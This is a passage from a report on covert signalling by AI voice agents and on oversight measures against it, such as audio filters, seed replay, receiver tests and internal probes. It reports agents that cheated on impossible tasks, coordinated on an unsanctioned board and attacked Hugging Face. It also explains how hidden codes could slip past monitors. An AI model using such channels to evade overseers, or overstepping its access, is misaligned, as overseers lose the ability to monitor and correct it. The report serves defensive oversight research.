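In July 2026, AI agents used a simple channel of this kind. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in cybersecurity experiments and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, many were unintentionally given impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they all had access to the same software repository. About 1,200 agents then sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a platform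 for sharing AI models. The agents used a board that OpenAI hadn't thought to close, rather than a code hidden in innocent-looking material.

A hidden code also works only if the sender and receiver interpret it the same way. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) points out that secure methods need a key, or something similar, that only the two parties share. Usually both parties also need the same model. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, when a model runs on a company's servers, the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities from one run to the next, which makes messages harder to recover.

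Simple codes avoid these requirements, but the parties still have to agree on what each signal means. If a short pause and a long pause stand for yes and no, there are two possible codes, and two agents that choose independently will agree half the time. With the 12 combinations of pitch contour and pause in the earlier example, there are about 479 million ways to match combinations to messages, so two agents would have almost no chance of picking the same one by luck. They would need a shared habit, a way to negotiate, or feedback about which guesses were right.

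In many voice systems, one component controls the sound and another is better able to invent a code. GPT-Live delegates harder questions to a separate model, and ElevenLabs lets developers connect its voice software to any language model. If the language model has the information to be hidden and is better at planning, it has to instruct the voice component before it can use the sound. Those instructions would probably be text, which a monitor can read. A voice component working alone might lack the information, the skill to encode it, or both.

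This last argument rests mainly on how the systems are designed. There seems to be no published comparison of how well a voice model and the text model behind it can hide information. A voice model that delegates difficult questions might still be able to hide information by varying its pauses.

There is little reason for a code to develop in ordinary training, either. A voice agent scored on customers' ratings would not raise its score by signalling to a machine. The sales example required a second agent that received the audio, a score based on what that agent did, and a penalty for saying the same thing in words. Developers could create these conditions by accident, but nothing suggests that they are common.

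### Why it still might

Copies of one model have the same training, so when they have to agree on a code, they are likely to make the same choice among several that would work. Separate copies succeeded in *For Your Eyes Only*, which shows that shared training can be enough for this in text. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* describes a related effect, in which agents that train together can settle on arbitrary conventions that independently trained agents don't know.

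Speech may let two agents share a code without negotiating one, because tone already has conventional meanings. For example, an apologetic voice suggests bad news, and a hesitant one suggests doubt. Even agents from different developers might share these associations, because both learned from human speech. But overseers know them too, so such a code would be less private than an arbitrary one. An overseer with access to the model could also use another copy as a listener, since it would interpret tone the same way as the intended receiver.

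Agents also have less need to adopt a code at the same time if the signal starts as a leak. In the sales example, the first agent's speech already varied slightly with spending before the second agent responded to it, so either agent could improve a little at a time.

Calls between AI agents are also becoming more common. In September 2026, *The Anti-Granola is here* (Mehta, 2026) reported that two personal agents, Instinct and Meta's Muse, had just become able to make calls for their users, and that some such agents could call only businesses. Mehta expected common standards for AI-to-AI calls in the coming months. By November, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reported that paying subscribers could have Muse schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold. Many businesses already use AI to answer the phone, so some of these calls will be between two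 agents.

In a call between two AI agents, a machine that can measure the audio precisely receives any hidden signal, and there may be no human listening who might notice something odd. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly could also get feedback, for instance from whether a negotiation succeeded. However, the two agents will often come from different developers. If four companies had 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market for both making and answering calls, and the pairings were random, only 30% of AI-to-AI calls would have the same company's model at both ends. Some of those would involve different versions with different habits.

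The argument about simpler channels is strong today, but it gets weaker as companies close those channels. Suppose a developer isolates its agents, restricts their tools and monitors their transcripts very well, but doesn't check the audio. If training then rewards an agent for getting information past the monitoring, audio may be the easiest channel left.

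## What would oversight of voice agents need?

Software that analyzes the waveform can recognize known voices and noises, but some hidden messages are impossible to detect from the audio alone. A company that wants to keep its voice agents from leaking information therefore needs other safeguards too. It can reduce how much hidden information the audio can carry, check that its servers generated the audio as they were supposed to, observe how the receiver reacts, or examine the model's internal activity. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards only on text, so this section's figures for speech are extrapolations.

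### Limiting what gets out

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that all of an AI agent's outgoing text, images and audio would have to pass through. Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, assumes that an attacker has already taken over the agent, for instance through a malicious web page, but doesn't control the computer it runs on. The monitor mostly alters or delays messages in ways that should destroy hidden data, rather than trying to decide whether a message contains a secret. Tests then measure how much hidden data still gets through.

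The measure is the mutual information between the hidden bit that the attacker sends, X, and the bit that the receiver reads, Y:

I(X;Y) = the sum over all pairs (x, y) of p(x,y) × log2(p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y)))

Here p(x,y) is how often the attacker sends x and the receiver reads y. If the attacker sends random bits, the result is one bit when the receiver is always right and zero when its readings are unrelated to what the attacker sent. Metere prefers mutual information to a capacity calculated from the receiver's accuracy. A receiver that guesses at random will rarely score exactly 50% in a short test, and the accuracy formula gives a capacity above zero for any other score, even though no information got through. Mutual information is also slightly too high in small samples, but a standard correction subtracts 1/(2N ln 2) for N test bits, or about 0.0007 bits when N is 1,000.

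A company could test its own voice service by hiding random bits in the pitch, pauses and fine detail of its agent's speech, sending the audio through the real processing steps and phone connection, and calculating how many bits arrive. A result of zero would apply only to the hiding methods and receivers tested.

Metere's audio filter deletes frequencies outside the range of human hearing (20 to 20,000 Hz) and those far weaker than the loudest frequency in the clip. Without the filter, receivers correctly read 100% of the bits hidden in ultrasonic tones and 99.4% of those hidden in audible-range tones with a thousandth of the amplitude of the loudest sound. With the filter, they correctly read 52.7% and 51.1%, close to guessing.

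These results are little evidence about voice agents. Audio with 24,000 samples per second can't contain frequencies above 12,000 Hz, so a typical speech model can't hide a message in ultrasound. Metere illustrates the filter with a chord of three pure notes. Almost all other frequencies in the chord are empty, so the filter can delete them without harm. Speech spreads its energy over many frequencies, and a message in the texture of a consonant could be as loud as the consonant. A code in pitch or pauses would pass through the filter, because it is designed to preserve what people hear.

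The design also lets audio skip the filter if it carries a valid digital signature from an approved program, such as a text-to-speech engine. It relies on signatures because, Metere argues, no classifier can reliably tell real speech or music from data disguised as sound. This stops a hijacked agent from slipping its own sound file into a message, but it doesn't help if the approved speech model hides the data, because the signature proves only where the audio came from. Metere accepts that a compromised program could keep signing any audio until someone restarted it.

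The monitor also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination. Suspicious messages use up the budget, which refills at a fixed rate. When it is empty, the monitor delays or blocks any more of them. For text, the monitor can calculate an upper limit on the hidden bits from the message itself. For example, n characters of base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, hold at most 6n bits. Speech has no such simple rule, so a voice service would probably have to deduct a fixed amount per minute. At 72 bits per minute, as in the phrase-boundary example, a limit of ten minutes per caller would let out up to 720 bits, which is enough for five 128-bit keys but not for a database.

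Timing needs a separate defence. Metere's monitor can release messages at a fixed pace, so that the gaps between them no longer depend on the agent. In tests this closed the timing channel completely, while rounding the release times left about a fifth of it open. A voice agent on a phone call could similarly start every reply a fixed time after the caller stops talking. This delay would have to be long enough for the slowest replies, so quick answers would wait too. A full-duplex agent would also have to give up interruptions and murmurs of agreement, and the pauses inside each reply could still carry hidden information.

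### Replaying conversations on a trusted machine

The replay check for sampler-level hiding is a form of inference verification, which checks that an output came from a particular model, run in the approved way. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a version of it to stop intruders from smuggling out a language model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, in its ordinary answers. The log records each answer's seed, a starting value that determines all its random numbers. A private process then picks a random sample of answers to check, so an intruder can't tell which ones will be checked.

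The trusted machine already has the complete answer, so it can check every position in a single pass instead of generating one token at a time. Checking is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer.

Once the seed is fixed, an intruder has little room to hide data. In the tests, only about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible value. For one 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity without detection, at a false-alarm rate below 1%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

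Replay can also reveal other kinds of tampering. *DiFR* (2025) tests whether the provider followed an agreed specification, which covers the model's weights and numerical precision as well as the seed. According to Rinberg and colleagues, this method can detect within 300 tokens, almost without error, that a model has been compressed to four-bit precision. It might therefore also reveal that an intruder had replaced a company's voice model with a copy trained to leak information.

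Replay can't detect a hidden signal that the model itself generates, because the trusted copy reproduces the signal token for token. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme offers no defense if leaking is the model's intended behavior.

They also assume that the intruder can't send information through timing. In a voice service, the log would include the pauses the model generates as audio tokens, but an intruder could still delay finished audio on its way to the caller. Someone could also alter the waveform at that stage, so the overseer would need to compare the decoded tokens with the audio that left the server.

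### When honest servers disagree

Small rounding differences prevent even an honest server from reproducing every token. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four text models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* and found harmless mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens. Between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless.

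Most harmless mismatches occur where two tokens are nearly tied and a rounding error changes which one is chosen. A mismatch where one token was clearly ahead is more suspicious. The detector starts with a score of one. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a factor that depends on whether the answer had a suspicious mismatch, so the score grows only if such mismatches keep occurring more often than they do on an honest server. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. However long the detector runs, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, provided the model, the equipment and the kinds of request have not changed since calibration.

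The detector caught every intruder who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An intruder who knows the seed can hide bits only at the near-ties, where mismatches don't look suspicious. The detector still caught every such leak from one model, Qwen3-32B, at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. But it missed every leak from another, Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 0.030 bits per token through 250 answers. At roughly 280 tokens per answer, those 250 answers could have carried about 2,000 bits, enough for 16 encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such slow leaks can still get small secrets out.

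Moshi uses 100 tokens per second, so a leak of 0.030 bits per token would amount to 3 bits per second, enough to send a 128-bit key in about 42 seconds. That is still far below the 200 bits per second in the earlier example. The actual rate depends on how often audio tokens are nearly tied, which these experiments didn't measure.

Keeping the random numbers from the server for as long as possible makes the intruder's task harder. Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit for a system in which the server gets the random number for the next token only after committing to the current one. Such a system would need 100 exchanges per second for a model like Moshi, which might be hard to fit into a live call.

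*Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) gives some idea of what replay would involve for audio. In the speech models it describes, a large network generates the first token in each frame, and a small network fills in the finer detail. The small network needs only that first token and the large network's internal state, so researchers who had saved both could re-run it alone. With a new seed, 95% to 99% of the finer tokens changed, so replay would be of little use to an overseer who hadn't logged the original seed. The overseer would also have to recalculate the internal state, because an intruder who controlled the server could save a false one.

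### Comparing receivers

Someone who sends a hidden message usually wants the receiver to do something with it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, use this to detect codes from their effects. They compare a receiver that may know the code with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Each does a task with and without the suspicious signal, and the steganographic gap is

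gap = receiver's improvement − sentinel's improvement

Suppose two models, the receiver and the sentinel, guess whether a customer's account has a fraud warning, and half of the accounts do. Without the recording, both are right 50% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 55%. The receiver improves by 40 percentage points and the sentinel by 5, a gap of 35 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's improvement gives 0.875, the share of the useful information that only the receiver can extract.

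In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model to keep track of coin flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The gap was 92% of the receiver's improvement when the sentinel had learned no codewords, and 29% when it had learned to use "Sun" and "Moon". The test could in principle expose even a code that leaves no statistical trace, because it measures what the receiver can do with the message.

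A code that everyone understands produces no gap. The researchers also trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone, depending on the applicant's nationality. An untrained model predicted the loan decision from the summary as accurately as the trained one (88%). A voice agent that sounded hesitant whenever there was a fraud warning might escape the test for the same reason. The overseer should therefore also check whether the sentinel can guess the warning from the audio but not from the transcript. If it can, the sound is leaking information, whether or not anyone has agreed on a code.

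The method requires the overseer to replay the signal, observe the receiver's response without letting it do real harm, and see an effect soon afterwards. The overseer also has to choose a task that depends on the hidden information. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers readable. They found almost no gap when the task was to answer the original question, but a large one when it was to find a remark hidden in the words. A receiver that recognises the test could deliberately do badly. The method also fails if the receiver is a person with recording software, because the overseer cannot test that person.

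### Partners and outsiders

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, from October 2026, describes a test that doesn't need a special task. In a simulated market, the first letter of one seller's messages signaled whether another seller should hold its price (S) or lower it (L). A script generated the messages so that the first letter was unrelated to their ordinary meaning.

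The test reworded each message without changing its meaning and measured how much this changed the partner's next price. It also measured the effect on an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that had the partner's role but not its private instructions or notes. The score is the effect on the partner minus the effect on the outsider. A score of 1 would mean that rewording completely changed the partner's behavior and didn't affect the outsider. The score was 0.59 with the code, and between −0.10 and −0.01 in three kinds of market without a code.

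Text-level monitors did badly in the same markets. One that read only the speaker's messages found no collusion in any of 50 markets, including the 20 with a code. Another that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion.

This is good evidence that the test can find a simple code that people supplied. The experiment used one market simulation and one AI model, with ten markets in each condition, and the agents neither invented the code nor tried to evade the test. Rewording also doesn't remove any code that depends on what the speaker chooses to say. The test reworded only the latest message, so it would miss a code spread over earlier ones.

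The outsider had the same weights as the partner, which is a bigger problem for voice agents. If two copies of a speech model shared a code because of their training, the outsider could decode it too, and the score could be close to zero despite the code. An outsider from another developer would avoid this, but it might interpret speech differently for reasons unrelated to a code.

An audio version would keep the words and change the sound:

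1. Save everything that the receiving agent had when it heard the message, including the incoming audio and its own instructions.
2. Have a trusted text-to-speech model read the transcript in a fixed voice.
3. Play the original and the new version to the receiving agent and an outsider, several times each, and record what they do next.
4. Compare how much the change of sound affects each of them.

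Ordinary tone should affect the partner and the other listener similarly. For instance, both might offer a refund sooner to an angry voice, and the difference between them would still be small. If only the partner reacted, the overseer could locate the code by changing one feature at a time, for example by making all the pauses equal.

The repeated runs are necessary because agents can respond differently to the same input. The market study used five replies to each version and subtracted the variation between identical runs. With a full-duplex agent, even a slightly different pause could change who speaks next, so the comparison would have to stop at the agent's first reaction. Calls between companies are also harder to test, because neither company can normally replay the other's agent.

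### Probes inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's internal activity. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) fine-tuned text models to take a four-letter secret in the prompt and hide it in their next 32 tokens, one bit per token. They then trained probes on both the fine-tuned and original models. Because the secret is in the prompt, even the original models might contain some trace of it, so the comparison shows how much the fine-tuning added.

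The probes found the secrets with up to 33% higher accuracy in the fine-tuned models. For most of the hiding schemes, probes on the last layer predicted 95% to 100% of the hidden bits, compared with about 60% in the original models. The probes are useful because, as Westphal and colleagues also showed, a model can hide a lot of data while its output text changes no more than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

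However, probes for individual bits require knowledge of the hiding scheme, and they did poorly with one combination of methods. A second kind of probe, which predicted the secret directly, didn't require this knowledge and worked more widely, although its results were less clear for one model. Both kinds need access to the model's internal activity, so only the developer or a trusted auditor could use them. They also need an unmodified model for comparison, which may not exist if the behavior developed during the original training. Westphal and colleagues warn that attackers may eventually train models to evade probes.

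Probes can also detect prosody. Koduru, Alharthi and colleagues, in *Subliminal Prosody Learning*, trained a few layers of three audio-language models to classify emotions in speech. Probes on the other layers then became better at detecting emotion, by an average of 32, 22 and 14 percentage points in the three models. But only the model with the largest improvement significantly changed its responses to match the speaker's emotion, so the other two apparently didn't use the information about emotion that the probes detected.

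A customer service model needs account data to do its job, so finding that data inside the model with a probe isn't evidence of a leak. A stronger test would be to add or remove a fraud warning while keeping the words fixed, and see whether the probabilities of the audio tokens change.

This comparison requires much less speech than listening to the output does. In the earlier example, a warning raised the probability of a long pause from 40% to 60%, and an overseer who could only listen needed about 85 pauses to gather ten bits of evidence. The developer can read both probabilities directly from the model after a single pause. The comparison would also work if a secret key made the pauses look random to outsiders, because changing the warning would still change the probabilities at each point.

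Some differences will be innocent, because a voice delivering bad news may reasonably sound more serious. The tests would also need to be repeated for different voices. In *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, a simple classifier that worked on the audio tokens of one voice didn't transfer to others.

### Delay, computing time and privacy

Replay, receiver tests and probes can run after a call has ended, so the caller doesn't have to wait. Re-speaking the transcript and releasing replies at a fixed pace happen during the call and make the conversation slower and less expressive. But they prevent leaks starting with the first call, while the other methods only discover them later.

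Replaying 1% of calls would add only about 0.1% to 0.3% to the computing bill if checking a call costs a tenth to a third as much as generating it. But a leak in a single call would escape the check 99% of the time. If an intruder used 100 calls, the company would have a 63% chance of replaying at least one of them.

The privacy risk is harder to avoid. A speech-to-speech model's reply depends on the caller's voice as well as the words, so replaying the call requires a recording of the caller. He and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could identify 12 public figures from clips whose words didn't reveal who was speaking. Its accuracy on the clips it answered ranged from 11.5% to 100%, depending on the person. Recordings that a company keeps for safety could therefore also help someone identify its customers.

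Several laws may apply to such an archive. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires informed written consent before a company collects voiceprints, and lets people sue for damages. California's privacy law covers voice recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint. Storing audio tokens instead of recordings would reduce a five-minute file from 14.4 megabytes to about 41 kilobytes at Moshi's rate. But it would do little for privacy, because the decoder can turn the tokens back into a recognisable voice.

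A company could keep only the calls it intends to check, as long as the server that runs the model can't identify which calls those are. It could also delete each recording after replaying it, since the detector of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues only needs to keep a few running totals from one answer to the next. Searching for patterns across many calls requires keeping data longer, but for signals in prosody the company could store measurements such as pause lengths and delete the audio.

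### Keeping secrets away from the voice

Under the principle of least privilege, a long-established rule in computer security, each part of a system gets only the access it needs. He and colleagues argue that companies should apply this rule when choosing between cascaded and speech-to-speech systems. An assistant that only carries out spoken commands may work well from a transcript, so its language model wouldn't need the caller's voice. A pronunciation tutor needs the sound, but perhaps not the features that reveal who is speaking.

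He and colleagues discuss two objections to splitting up the system. The first is that it adds complexity, and that it might be simpler to train one model to refuse improper requests. They reply that their prompts easily got around GPT-4o's refusals. The second is that singling out audio may seem odd, since image models can infer private information too. They reply that speech is unusually easy to separate, because transcription keeps the words and discards the rest.

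That argument is about what a model can learn from incoming audio, but the principle is just as useful for outgoing audio. A component that controls the sound shouldn't have information that the caller isn't supposed to learn. A cascaded system already works this way. Its text-to-speech model has only the sentence it must read, so it can't put a fraud warning into the pitch of the voice unless the text model first encodes the warning in the text.

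The drawback is that the voice doesn't respond as well to the caller. A company could recover some expressiveness by letting the text model choose one of four speaking styles for each sentence. This would reopen a small channel of up to 2 bits per sentence. At ten sentences per minute, sending a 128-bit key would take more than six minutes, and a text-level monitor could read every choice of style.

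Some speech-to-speech systems could use a similar separation. GPT-Live already sends harder questions to another model. A company could keep the customer's file with that other model and give the voice model only what the caller is allowed to hear. The voice model would keep its natural timing and tone, but it couldn't reveal a fraud warning it never received. It could still send other information, such as a signal to another copy of itself, and the answers it received might contain hints about the rest of the file.

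For customer data, withholding the secret is probably the best first step, because it requires no detection and works even against codes nobody has thought of. Replay is a sensible addition where intruders are the main concern. Receiver tests and probes aren't ready for routine monitoring of speech, but a developer could already run the comparison with and without a secret before releasing a model.

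The table shows how well each safeguard would address the two main ways of hiding information in the sound. Most of the entries for speech are inferences from how the methods work.

| Safeguard | Sampler-level hiding | Model-level hiding | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter | Removes very faint or inaudible tones, if the speech isn't exempt | The same | Possible damage to speech |
| Budget for each caller | Limits the total, but small secrets get out | The same | Limits on legitimate calls |
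| Fixed delay before replies | Removes codes in reply timing | The same | Slower, less natural conversation |
| Re-speaking from a transcript | Removes nearly everything except wording | The same | Delay and lost expressiveness |
| Replay with logged seeds | Catches all but slow leaks | Not covered | Recordings of callers, some computing |
| Receiver tests | Could find codes that a testable agent acts on | The same | Access to the receiving agent, many repeated runs |
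| Probes | Not covered | May find signs of known secrets | Access to the model and a clean version |
| Comparing speech with and without a secret | Not covered | Finds signals that depend on the secrets in the test | Access to the model, and a good guess about what to vary |
| Keeping secrets from the component that speaks | Doesn't stop an intruder who gets the secret elsewhere | Prevents leaks of what the component never receives | Less responsive speech, more complex design |
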